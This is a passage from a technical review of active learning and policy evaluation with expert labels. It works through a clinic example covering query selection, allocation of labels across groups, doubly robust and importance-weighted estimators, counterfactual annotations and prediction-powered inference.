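3. draws many plausible outcomes for the new patient under every action, and counts how often each action comes first;
4. calculates the entropy of those frequencies, and averages it over repeated sampled answers.

With 300 candidate questions and 30 sampled answers for each, choosing one query requires refitting the model 9,000 times. Filstroff and colleagues consider this acceptable where labels are expensive and good decisions are valuable, as in medicine. Choosing a query for many future patients adds little computation, because the program only has to add up their entropies after each refit.

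They ran three tests, each with 10 queries and 200 random splits of the data. The answers to the queries came from the datasets. The first test used artificial data with four actions, and the second used the infant data with three. The third used records of 606 patients with suspected knee osteoarthritis, where the decision was a choice among five follow-up times. Their strategy gave the highest share of correct decisions in all three tests. Its lead was largest on the knee data, where the alternatives barely improved on having no new labels.

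Part of this lead arises because each test scored a single patient, and most of the competing strategies ignored which patient that was. A fairer comparison is with the strategy that seeks information about that patient's outcomes. It was among the best in Sundin and colleagues' tests but did poorly overall in these tests. With more actions to choose from, it can waste queries on predicting the outcome of an action that is very unlikely to be the best. This supports targeting queries at the decision, though neither set of tests measured a policy for a whole population, which is what the clinic needs.

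Neither score reflects how bad a wrong decision would be. A fourth symptom might have plausible rates of 9.0% and 9.2%. The best action is as uncertain as it is for back pain, so the entropy is again 1 bit, but knowing the true rate would save only 0.005 per letter, compared with 0.38 for back pain.

In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) found that Filstroff and colleagues' strategy can also quickly produce high confidence in a choice that fails if the patient's data shift slightly. For example, a treatment may look best at the recorded cholesterol level but be a bad choice at a slightly higher one. Their version of the strategy scores each action by its worst outcome within a chosen range around the recorded value. In an artificial problem with three actions, it chose actions with better average and worst-case outcomes under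 such shifts, but the chosen action can be worse when the recorded value is exactly right.

### How many cases to take from each group

A clinic can decide how many labels to collect for each kind of patient instead of scoring individual cases. *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) studies this choice for a population divided into $k$ groups, where group $j$ has share $p_j$. The program must recommend one of $n$ actions for each group, and each of its $T$ samples reveals the reward of one action in one group. Samples from one group give no information about the others.

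If group $j$ receives a share $q_j$ of the samples, its simple regret in the worst case is proportional to $\sqrt{n/(Tq_j)}$. Weighting the groups by size gives a total proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{T}}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{p_j}{\sqrt{q_j}}.$$

To minimise this, the last sample given to each group must reduce the total by the same amount. The reduction from one more sample is proportional to $p_j q_j^{-3/2}$, and setting it equal across groups gives the two-thirds-power rule:

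$$q_j \propto p_j^{2/3}.$$

Small groups therefore get more than their proportional share of the samples, but less than an equal split would give them. If two groups make up 90% and 10% of patients, the rule divides 100 samples into 81 and 19. This lowers the regret bound by only about 3% compared with random sampling, which could match it with 6% more samples. An equal split would be worse than random sampling.

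The rule improves most on random sampling when one group is large and many others are tiny. The improvement can then grow in proportion to $k^{1/4}$, where $k$ is the number of groups. With one large group and 99 groups that each have a 0.1% share, random sampling has a bound about 1.5 times as high as the rule's and would need about 2.3 times as many samples to match it.

A clinic can often get the full benefit by choosing only a few of the cases and drawing the rest at random. In the 90–10 example, it could draw 90 letters at random, about 81 from the large group and 9 from the small one, and then pick 10 more from the small group. If the clinic doesn't know each group's share, it can estimate the shares from the random letters. Shahverdikondori and colleagues' algorithm for unknown shares starts with random cases for this reason, and with enough samples it matches the rate of the rule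 for known shares.

A test of the rule used stored film ratings, with five films and 14 groups defined by age and sex. With a standard bandit method used within each group, simple regret after 15,000 ratings was 0.0047 for random sampling, 0.0031 for the two-thirds rule and 0.0033 for the algorithm that had to learn the shares. After 2,500 ratings, the figures were 0.0253, 0.0228 and 0.0257, in the same order, with overlapping confidence intervals. So the benefit took thousands of ratings to appear, even with only 70 combinations of film and group.

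### When cases share information

The rewards of different cases usually have something in common, and a label for one patient then helps with others. Brunskill and colleagues assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi(x,a)$ of the case and the action, with unknown weights. Their algorithm chooses pairs of cases and actions to make the following quantity small:

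$$\Gamma = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\,\phi(x,a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x,a)\Big],$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ adds up $\phi\phi^\top$ over the sampled pairs, plus a small constant term. $\Gamma$ is the average uncertainty over the cases that will arrive later, counting the least certain action for each. Picking the ideal set of pairs is computationally intractable, so the algorithm instead finds the best *probabilities* for sampling them, which standard optimisation software can do. It then draws all $T$ pairs from those probabilities and fits the weights by regression.

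If cases arrive at random, $\Gamma$ is on average at least $d/T$ (when the constant term is negligible), however the program chooses the actions. If the program also chooses the cases, $\Gamma$ can fall to a constant divided by $T$. The regret bound depends on the square root of $\Gamma$, so it can improve by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. Brunskill and colleagues get this gain in a constructed problem with one very common type of case and $d-1$ rare types, each with a probability of $1/d^2$. Labels for the common type give no information about the rare ones. With $d=50$, random sampling would draw any given rare type about once in 2,500 cases. In other problems there may be no gain.

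One test used the records of 5,650 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, and the task was to choose a low, medium or high dose for each. Giving everyone the same dose would be wrong for 38% of the patients. The algorithm often needed 5,000 fewer samples to reach about the same error rate as methods that picked patients at random. On a task of recommending one of five jokes to 2,000 users, it sometimes needed 1,500 fewer. Both tests took their rewards from stored data. These reductions are large, but the tests also used many samples, and the theoretical guarantee only applies above a number of samples that grows roughly with $d^2$, so a clinic that can get only 100 labels should not expect the same benefit.

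The algorithm chooses all the cases before seeing any answers, which is a practical advantage for a clinic because several specialists could work through the list at the same time. Most of the strategies described earlier have to wait for each answer before choosing the next question.

### A handful of labels, now or never

Some cases are available only briefly. To measure how much cold vines can survive, a vineyard manager must cut buds and send them to a laboratory, and can usually afford two to five measurements a season. Each day the manager either takes a sample or loses the chance to learn that day's value. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (Goebel, Solow and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Its "experts" are existing prediction models for other crops or grape varieties, and the laboratory supplies the labels.

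With so few labels, the program can't train a new model, so it takes a weighted average of the existing models' predictions. After each measurement, it reduces the weights of models with large errors. The score for each day is the weighted variance of the predictions, so a model that has performed badly has little influence on when to sample. The program divides the season into as many equal periods as it has labels and takes one sample in each.

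It still has to pick a good day without knowing how later days will score. The classic *secretary rule* is to observe the first 37% of the period without choosing, then take the first day that scores higher than every earlier one. Goebel and colleagues instead use weather records from earlier years, which need no labels. One of their rules averages the highest scores from past years and sets a threshold that starts at about 63% of that average and falls to 0 by the end of the period. The other tries many fixed thresholds on the past years and keeps the best one.

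The table shows the prediction errors with two labels per season, for one simulated crop and for the average of eight real grape varieties.

| Choice of days | Soil nitrogen under sorghum (simulated) | Cold hardiness of grapes |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 2.95 | 1.58 |
| Evenly spaced | 2.37 | 1.64 |
| Secretary rule | 2.21 | 1.52 |
| Falling threshold from past years | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| Fixed threshold from past years | 1.53 | 1.51 |

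The sorghum result is among the best in the simulations. For the grapes, using past weather barely improved the secretary rule with two labels, and two evenly spaced labels gave worse results than none. Goebel and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller partly because the real measurements were noisy. They also had to use a neural network to estimate the laboratory results for most days, although they measured the final errors against real samples.

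### Experts who decline, and labels that cost more

Unlike in the settings described so far, an expert may refuse to label a case. A doctor may refuse to order a biopsy that a program requests, even if the result would be informative, and an insurance investigator may not think a claim is worth pursuing. Gao and colleagues call this active learning with instance rejection. Examining a request takes the expert some time even if they reject it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, examining a case uses 1 unit of the budget and labeling it uses 5 more.

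If the expert agrees to label case $x$ with probability $e(x)$, the expected information gain is $e(x)\,I(x)$. The program doesn't know $e(x)$ at first, so it fits a second model to the expert's past acceptances and refusals. Gao and colleagues then add a term for what the expert's response would teach this second model:

$$\text{score}(x) = e(x)\,I(x) + I_{\text{accept}}(x).$$

Early on, the added term leads the program to test which cases the expert is willing to label. The term shrinks as the expert's habits become clear. If the expert is equally likely to accept any case, $e(x)$ does not affect the ranking, and ordinary information gain is enough.

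This score ignores the difference in cost between a refusal and a label. Suppose one case has an information gain of 0.5 bits and a 10% chance of acceptance, while another has a gain of 0.2 bits and a 90% chance. Once the program has learned the expert's habits, the scores are 0.05 and 0.18, so the program ranks the second case much higher. But the expected costs are 1.5 and 5.5 units, so both cases yield about 0.033 bits per unit of cost.

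*Cost-Aware Near-Optimal Policy Learning* (He-Yueya, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of ratio to plan experiments in which some actions cost far more than others, such as paying for a ride to court rather than sending a text message. One of its algorithms picks the action with the most uncertainty per unit of cost. In simulations based on court attendance and voting data, the paper's cost-aware algorithms learned near-optimal policies for less money than methods that ignored costs. However, the ratio is only a rule of thumb. The paper cites research on a related search problem in which choosing the best expected improvement per unit of cost was suboptimal.

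## How is the expected reward of a policy estimated from expert labels?

Once the specialist has labelled some letters, the clinic still has to estimate a policy's expected reward, $V(\pi)$, over all the letters. If it had a random sample of letters and knew the reward of the policy's action for each, it could simply average those rewards. But its records contain only the results of actions that somebody took, and its labels cover only the letters that an acquisition strategy picked. Both kinds of selection can distort the average.

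Suppose the clinic scores each patient's health after three months on a scale from 0 to 1. It has records of 100 patients, half with headaches and half with rashes. Urgent appointments were scarce, so a lottery gave them to 80% of the headache patients and 20% of the rash patients. With an urgent appointment, headache patients scored 0.6 on average and rash patients 0.9. The clinic wants to know what the average score would be if every patient had an urgent appointment. The answer is 0.75, but the 50 patients who had urgent appointments averaged 0.66, because 40 of them had headaches.

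### Three estimators

The *direct method* fits a reward model $\hat r(x,a)$ to the records and averages its predictions for the actions that the policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat r(x_i,\pi(x_i)).$$

A model with a separate prediction for each symptom gives the correct estimate, 0.75. A cruder model that ignores the symptom predicts 0.66 for everyone, so its estimate is 0.66. The direct method is unbiased only if the model's errors average to zero over the actions the policy chooses. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that a model fitted without reference to the new policy may be most accurate for cases and actions that hardly matter for evaluating that policy.

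*Importance weighting* needs no reward model. Let $\mu(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the old procedure took action $a$ in context $x$. The estimator uses only the records in which the old action matches the policy's choice, and divides each reward by the probability of that action:

$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\mathbf 1[a_i=\pi(x_i)]}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A match happens with probability $\mu$ and contributes $r/\mu$, so the average contribution is $r$, just as in importance-weighted active learning. In the example, each headache patient with an urgent appointment counts as 1.25 patients and each rash patient as 5, which gives $(40\times1.25\times0.6+10\times5\times0.9)/100=0.75$. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are right and the old procedure had some chance of taking every action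 that the policy would take.

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat r(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbf 1[a_i=\pi(x_i)]}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

The crude model's prediction of 0.66 is 0.06 too high for headaches and 0.24 too low for rashes. The correction is therefore $(-40\times1.25\times0.06+10\times5\times0.24)/100=0.09$, which brings the estimate back to 0.75. The table shows what happens if the clinic has also lost its lottery records and assumes everyone had a 50% chance.

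| Mistake | Direct method | Importance weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model ignores the symptom | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Clinic assumes a 50% chance for everyone | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Both mistakes | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The doubly robust estimate fails only when both the model and the probabilities are wrong. Dudík and colleagues show that its bias is

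$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}\right)(\hat r-r)\right],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the assumed probability, $r$ here stands for the true average reward, and the expectation is over the policy's choices. The two errors multiply, so if the first factor is 0.1 and the model is off by 0.1, the bias is only 0.01. Statisticians had used the idea since the 1970s, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) brought it to contextual bandits.

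An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in any one sample. Importance weighting adds a variance of $r^2(1-\mu)/\mu$ per record. For a reward of 0.9 this is 3.2 when $\mu$ is 20%, and 80 when $\mu$ is 1%. Doubly robust estimation replaces $r^2$ with the square of the model's error, which is usually much smaller. If patients with the same symptom all had the same score, the standard error in the example would be 0.13 for importance weighting, 0.04 for doubly robust estimation with the crude model and 0.015 with the accurate one. Noise in the rewards adds variance to both methods, and adds more as $\mu$ shrinks. The direct method uses no weights, so its variance is usually the lowest, but collecting more records does not remove the bias of a badly chosen model.

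These guarantees assume that the clinic fits the reward model on separate records. A model tends to have smaller errors on the records it was fitted to than on new ones, so reusing those records makes the correction too small. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds that the policy must not depend on the records used to evaluate it. But splitting 100 expert labels leaves few in each set, and Dudík and colleagues reused the same data when they trained policies.

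"Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning" tested the estimators on nine standard classification datasets. It simulated missing feedback by picking one class at random for each example and revealing only whether that class was correct, according to the dataset's label. The direct method, with a linear model, had a much larger bias than the others. Doubly robust estimation had a smaller overall error than importance weighting, and policies trained on its estimates were more accurate.

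### When the system chooses which cases to label

The same arithmetic applies when the acquisition strategy selects the letters. Suppose the clinic wants to know what share of letters its policy sorts correctly, and the specialist labels 100 of them. Half of all letters are hard. The policy sorts 60% of the hard letters and 95% of the easy ones correctly, so its true accuracy is 0.775. If the strategy sends the specialist 80 hard letters and 20 easy ones, the policy will be right on about 48 of the hard letters and 19 of the easy ones. The plain average is then about 0.67, and more queries chosen the same way would not bring it closer to 0.775.

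To correct this, the clinic weights each label by its group's share of all letters divided by the group's share of the queries. A hard letter gets a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and an easy one $0.5/0.2=2.5$, so the estimate becomes $(48\times0.625+19\times2.5)/100=0.775$. If a label covers only the action that somebody took, the weight must reflect both the chance of querying the case and the chance of that action, because the chance of having the data is their product.

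Weighting cannot correct the estimate if the strategy never queries an easy letter. The hard letters contribute $0.5\times0.6=0.30$, and there are no labels to represent the other half. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the resulting bias is exactly the contribution of the ignored cases, here 0.475. Rescaling the weights would give 0.60, but this assumes that easy letters are as difficult as hard ones. The clinic could conclude from these labels only that the true accuracy is between 0.30 and 0.80. A reward model could predict the rewards for the easy letters, but the clinic would have no way to check those predictions.

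This problem is common because many acquisition strategies always query the highest-scoring case, which leaves every other case with no chance of being chosen. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a case at random some fraction of the time, or turning the scores into probabilities so that high-scoring cases are more likely to be chosen but the others still can be. The system must also record these probabilities as it selects cases.

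There is a complication, since the clinic won't ask about the same letter twice and the chances change after every query. If the archive holds $N$ letters and the program picks the $m$th letter with probability $q_m$ from those that remain, an unbiased estimate after that query is

$$\hat V_m=\frac1N\left(\sum_{t=1}^{m-1} r_t+\frac{r_m}{q_m}\right).$$

The sum is the reward on the letters already labelled, and $r_m/q_m$ estimates the total reward on the rest. Averaging $\hat V_m$ over all the queries also gives an unbiased estimate, but it counts early queries more heavily than late ones. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a version that removes this imbalance, which usually lowers the variance.

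The estimate can be very unstable when random queries are rare, because importance weights add their own variance (*On the reusability of samples in active learning*, 2022). If 99 of the clinic's 100 queries go to hard letters, the one easy letter has a weight of 50. The estimate is then about 0.80 if the policy sorted that letter correctly and 0.30 if it did not.

Weighting the labels to correct for how they were selected matters more for evaluation than for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that this correction helped when fitting simple models such as linear regression, but could be useless or even harmful for neural networks. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) gives their explanation, which is that two biases partly cancel. Overfitting makes a network's losses look too low, while a training set full of difficult cases makes them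 look too high. A clinic could therefore train a neural network on unweighted labels and still need weights to measure how well it performs.

### Splitting the reward into an outcome and a decision

An estimator can also save queries by using them only for what the clinic cannot learn for free. The estimator that Huang and colleagues use to decide which facts to show a clinician works this way. A known scoring rule combines the true diagnosis $y$ with the clinician's decision. The archived diagnoses train a model $\hat p(y\mid x)$ without any queries, and the paid queries train a second model, $\hat M$, to imitate the clinician. If $x_b$ is the part of the record that the clinician sees, the estimated reward is

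$$\hat f(x,b)=\sum_y \hat p(y\mid x)\,r\big(y,\hat M(x_b)\big).$$

Suppose the first model gives a patient a 30% chance of being urgent, and the second predicts that a clinician who sees only the symptoms has an 80% chance of marking the letter urgent. With the clinic's penalties, the expected loss is $0.3\times0.2\times10+0.7\times0.8\times1=1.16$. If also showing the medication list raises the predicted chance to 90%, the expected loss falls to 0.93, so the program should show the list.

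The imitating model is meant to reproduce the clinician's mistakes. A clinician who marks too many letters urgent does not bias the estimate, because the true outcomes come from the archive. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the estimator did well even with a simulated expert who put too much weight on a single misleading feature. In another test, the system also chose which of four simulated experts to consult. Each expert was trained on a different cluster of cases, and the system reached the highest possible reward on the two datasets with the fewest features.

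Their analysis suggests why this works. The error in the estimated reward is at most a constant times the error of the imitating model, plus another constant times the error of the outcome model. With $d$ features, $t$ random queries and enough free data, this bound shrinks as $t^{-1/(d+2)}$. The bound for a single model that predicts the reward from the features and the choice of what to show shrinks as $t^{-1/(2d+2)}$. With three features, halving the bound takes 32 times as many queries for the split estimator and 256 times as many for the single model. However, the proof assumes a bounded reward, and most experiments used the logarithm of the probability given to the correct diagnosis, which has no lower bound.

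The formula also assumes that the clinician has no information about the patient beyond what the program records. Suppose a clinician who examines patients in person marks exactly the right 30% as urgent. The true loss is 0, but a program that has only the 30% chance of urgency and the 30% chance of an urgent decision would treat the two as independent and calculate a loss of $0.3\times0.7\times10+0.7\times0.3\times1=2.31$.

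### Asking about actions nobody took

When the records don't show the outcome of an action, the clinic can ask the specialist what would have happened if it had been taken, as Sundin and colleagues proposed. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) calls such a judgement a counterfactual annotation. It shows that simply adding an annotation to the records as an extra patient can produce a wrong estimate of the policy's expected reward, even if the annotation is correct.

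In their example, two types of case are equally common. Every action earns a reward of 1 in the first type and 0 in the second, so every policy earns 0.5 on average. The records contain one case of each type, both with the same action. An expert correctly states that the other action would also have earned 1 in the first case. If the program adds this as a third record, the first type seems to make up two-thirds of all cases, and the estimate for a new policy rises to 2/3.

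Tang and Wiens instead divide each patient's weight between the real outcome and the annotations, so that every patient still counts once. The estimate is unbiased if the annotations are right on average and either a record or an annotation can cover each action the policy would take. In a simulator of sepsis treatment that supplied perfect annotations, this reduced the typical error from 0.113 to 0.013. Simply adding the annotations as extra records raised it to 0.128. (The policy there made several decisions per patient, so each annotation had to cover the rest of the treatment.)

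*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) notes that clinicians may consistently over- or underestimate the effect of an uncommon treatment, so their annotations can be imperfect. Its method builds on doubly robust estimation, and the paper compares adding the annotations to the reward model, the weighted correction, or both.

In the clinic's lottery, this choice changes the estimate. Suppose the specialist is too optimistic about urgent appointments and predicts scores of 0.8 for headaches and 1.0 for rashes, instead of 0.6 and 0.9. If the clinic uses these guesses as outcomes for the 50 patients who had no urgent appointment, the estimate is 0.81. If the clinic instead uses the guesses only to fit the reward model, and the model reproduces them exactly, its predictions average 0.90. The correction, which uses only real outcomes, then subtracts 0.15, so the estimate is 0.75.

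Mandyam and colleagues proved that the estimate stays unbiased when the annotations are used only in the reward model. Using them in the correction, whether or not they are also used in the reward model, introduces a bias that grows with the annotators' own bias. The proof requires that the action probabilities are known and that every relevant action had some chance of appearing in the real records. It therefore does not cover a drug that the hospital has never prescribed, which is where a clinic would most want an expert's opinion. The records contain no outcomes for correcting the estimate for such a drug, so its accuracy depends entirely on the expert's guess.

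Their healthcare experiments mostly agree with the theory. None used annotations from clinicians:

- HeartSteps is a simulator of an exercise app that decides whether to send a notification. With simulated annotations, errors grew with the annotators' bias when the annotations entered the correction, but barely changed when they entered only the reward model. Random noise in the annotations had little effect on any version.
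- The sepsis test used a one-step version of a treatment simulator with eight possible treatments. When the reward model was also badly specified, the model-only version matched or beat the best alternative in both simulators.
- The potassium test used hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. The task was to evaluate the dosing policy for patients with kidney disease from the records of patients without it, and OpenAI's o1 language model wrote the annotations. With 100 annotations, the model-only version had the lowest error of all the methods. Further annotations helped at first and then made no difference.

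The potassium result is the most realistic but the hardest to interpret. The researchers had to estimate the action probabilities, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. They also took the true value from the average outcome of the kidney patients, who may respond differently to the same dose. In a separate artificial test, adding perfect annotations as extra records gave an error of 0.317, compared with 0.108 for doubly robust estimation without annotations.

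*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) shows that when annotations are used only in the reward model, the annotators' bias increases the variance of the estimate instead of biasing it, because a worse model needs larger corrections. In the lottery example, the standard error is 0.015 with an accurate model, and the optimistic guesses raise it to 0.022. Imperfect annotations can therefore be worse than none, so the clinic has to decide where they are worth buying.

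### When the expert is the standard

All these corrections require some true outcomes. If the specialist's labels are the only evidence, the estimators treat them as the truth, and even errors that are equally likely for either label can distort the result. Suppose 2% of patients with a certain symptom are urgent, and the specialist is right 90% of the time on urgent and routine letters alike. The specialist will call $0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.1=11.6\%$ of the letters urgent, mostly by mistake. Marking every such letter routine then has an estimated loss of 1.16 per letter, and marking them all urgent has an estimated loss of 0.88. The true losses are 0.20 and 0.98, so the clinic would pick the policy with nearly five times the true loss, and more labels of the same kind would only make it more confident in that choice.

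If the clinic knows the specialist's error rates, it can correct for them. The true share of urgent letters is $(0.116-0.1)/(0.9-0.1)=2\%$, where 0.116 is the share of letters the specialist calls urgent, 0.1 is the chance that the specialist calls a routine letter urgent, and 0.9 is the chance that the specialist recognises an urgent one. To learn those rates, the clinic needs cases with an independent answer, such as those of patients who later had a full examination.

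Asking a second specialist helps only with some errors. Two specialists who each make independent mistakes 10% of the time will disagree on 18% of the letters, which warns the clinic that some labels are wrong. But if both learned to regard a dangerous symptom as harmless, they will agree on the wrong label. Xiang and colleagues point out that mixing annotators with opposite biases can make the reward model less biased than either would alone.

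Sometimes no independent answer exists, as when a moderator judges whether a post is offensive. "Reward" then means agreement with a particular expert or panel. If a correct answer does exist and the expert gives it 90% of the time, a program that is always right will score 90% against the expert's labels, while one that copies the expert, mistakes included, will score 100%. An unbiased estimate of agreement can therefore rank the less accurate program higher.

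People must decide how to score even a measured outcome. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to predict a patient's blood test result after a different dose, then converted the result into a reward with a fixed formula. These annotations improved most of the estimates up to a point, especially when the old and new dosing policies differed greatly. The formula gives a reward of 1 within the normal range and gradually lowers it outside that range. For potassium, with a normal range of 3.5 to 5 mmol/L, a result of 6 earns 0.92, while the potassium test in *CANDOR* gives it 0. Potassium imbalances can cause cardiac arrest, so clinicians would have to decide how much worse a 6 is than a 5 before they could use either reward to choose a dosing policy.

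## Where do extra expert labels make a reward estimate more precise?

Weighting can remove the bias from a reward estimate, but the estimate's precision depends on how many labels each kind of case gets. If a single label has variance $A$, an average of $n$ labels has an error variance of $A/n$. Extra labels therefore help most for the kinds of cases where labels vary a lot and the clinic has few of them.

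Suppose the clinic has several averages to estimate, such as the policy's accuracy on each type of letter. Estimating average $q$ has importance $w_q$, and each label for it costs $c_q$. The clinic wants the smallest total error that its budget $B$ allows:

$$\min_{n}\ \sum_q \frac{w_qA_q}{n_q}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_q c_qn_q\le B.$$

One more label for average $q$ lowers the total by about $w_qA_q/n_q^2$. At the best allocation, this reduction per unit of cost is the same everywhere, since otherwise the clinic could gain by moving money from one average to another. This gives Neyman's rule:

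$$n_q\propto\sqrt{\frac{w_qA_q}{c_q}}.$$

Jerzy Neyman published the original version, for sample surveys, in 1934.

If two equally important tasks have variances of 0.239 and 0.024, their standard deviations are 0.489 and 0.155. Splitting 100 labels of equal cost in proportion to the standard deviations gives the tasks about 76 and 24 labels. The summed error variance is then $0.239/76+0.024/24=0.0041$, about 21% lower than the 0.0053 from an even split. The first task has ten times the variance but gets only about three times the labels, because each extra label for a task helps less than the one before. Splitting the labels in proportion to the variances, 91 to 9, would be no better than an even split.

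The rule also works for a single average over several groups, if each group's importance is set to the square of its share of the population. In the earlier example, half of the clinic's letters were hard, and the policy sorted 60% of the hard letters and 95% of the easy ones correctly. The rule assigns 69 of 100 labels to the hard letters, which makes the error variance 13% lower than an even split would. Right-or-wrong labels vary most when accuracy is 50%, so the rule assigns more labels to large groups with accuracy near that level, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes. But the clinic can't estimate the variances until it has some labels.

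### Correcting cheap predictions with a few labels

An AI model can often predict the specialist's answer for every letter at little cost. The predictions may be biased, so the clinic can't simply average them, but it can use a few labels to measure the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

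The first term averages the predictions $f$ over $N$ unlabelled letters. The second subtracts the average prediction error on $n$ randomly chosen letters for which the clinic also has the specialist's answer $y$.

Suppose a language model checks the policy's decisions on last year's 50,000 letters and approves 85% of them. The specialist checks 100 random letters and finds that the model wrongly approved 9 decisions and wrongly rejected 1. The approval rate is therefore 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 77%.

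With so many predictions, nearly all the remaining error comes from the 100 labels. Their contribution depends on the variance of $f-y$, which is 0.094 here, while the variance of $y$ alone is 0.177. So 100 labels with the model give about as precise an estimate as 189 without it. A constant bias would not matter, because if every prediction were exactly 0.08 too high, a single label would be enough to correct them. Survey statisticians already used this estimator, and it has the same form as doubly robust estimation when every case has an equal chance of being labelled.

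Poor predictions can make the estimate worse. A model that approved decisions by tossing a coin would raise the variance from 0.177 to 0.43. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the predictions a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar y+\lambda\big(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar f_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the predictions. When predictions are plentiful, the best weight is the covariance of $f$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $f$, which is about 0.83 for the language model and 0 for the coin. With the best weight, the predictions can't make the estimate less precise, although estimating that weight from a handful of labels adds some error.

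### Learning the variances while spending the budget

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, combine this correction with Neyman's rule. For each task they take the variance that remains after the best correction, $\mathrm{Var}(y-\lambda f)$, and use it as $A$. A question on which people disagree widely may then need few labels, if the AI model predicts well who will give which answer. Their method learns the remaining variances from the same labels that it uses for the estimates:

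1. Buy a few labels for every task (three in the experiments).
2. For each task, fit $\lambda$ and calculate the variance of the corrected answers.
3. Add a bonus to that variance, which is larger for tasks with few labels.
4. Buy a label for the task with the highest value of $w(A+\text{bonus})/(cn^2)$, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The bonus protects against misleading early answers. If 80% of people would answer "yes" to a question, there is a 52% chance that the first three answers are identical. The estimated variance would then be 0, and without a bonus the program would stop asking that question. An early estimate can also be too high by chance, and the program then requests too many labels for that group. *TS-Neyman* (2026) handles both errors by applying Thompson sampling to the variance of each group.

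Ye and colleagues proved that their method's error exceeds that of the ideal allocation by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $(\ln B)/B^2$ as the budget $B$ grows. The total error shrinks more slowly, as $1/B$, so with a large budget only a negligible share of it comes from not knowing the variances. The proof covers a version of the method that uses a different bonus from the one in their experiments.

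The first test simulated both the human and the AI answers to 100 questions. It compared the method with an even split of labels that used the same AI correction. The method matched the error of an even split of 1,000 to 2,000 labels with 17.9% to 22.7% fewer labels.

The saving was much smaller with real answers. The program drew its labels from recorded answers to 68 multiple-choice questions in a survey of more than 2,000 people. GPT-4.1-mini had predicted each person's answers from their profile. With budgets of 2,000 labels or more, the method needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer labels than an even split. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. When the early answers to one of these happened to lean heavily one way, the estimated variance fell, and the program drew few further labels for that question while its estimate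 was still inaccurate.

In this survey, the remaining variances ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, the two values in the example above, but most pairs of questions were much closer together, so even an allocation based on the true variances would have reduced the error by only about 9% at 2,000 labels. The AI correction reduced it by about 2%. On 21 questions, the model predicted the same answer for everyone, which gives no information about how people differ. People also changed their answers between two rounds of the survey, and no prediction can remove that variation.

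### When an even split is nearly as good

Uneven allocation is only worthwhile if the tasks differ a lot in variance, importance or cost. If two tasks differ only in that one has twice the variance of the other, Neyman's rule gives an estimate with about 3% less variance than an even split. If a policy is right on 60% of one group and 80% of another group of the same size, the reduction is 1%. When Ye and colleagues gave the survey questions unequal importance, their method's error was up to 15% below that of an even split, but they made up these weights for the test.

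A bad guess about the variances can reduce precision by far more than a few percent. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used recorded human judgements of 19 question-answering systems to compare two ways of allocating 250 labels per system. People had judged whether the cited evidence supported each of a system's 1,000 answers, and an AI judge had scored the same answers. With each system's answers sorted into ten groups by AI score, one allocation gave each group labels in proportion to its size, and the other gave more labels to groups where the AI scores implied more variance.

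The uneven allocation lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the AI judge rated the answers in the top group as almost certain to have support, so that group got 5 labels instead of 25. The human judges had rejected 23% of those answers.

Sorting the answers by score had already used most of the information in the predictions. Across four datasets, the best linear correction after sorting reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5.3%. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a simple design that sorts the cases into groups by score, samples each group in proportion to its size and averages the human labels. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes a more elaborate method that uses predictions to choose individual cases. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a version of it beat the simple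 design for only 7 of the 19 systems.

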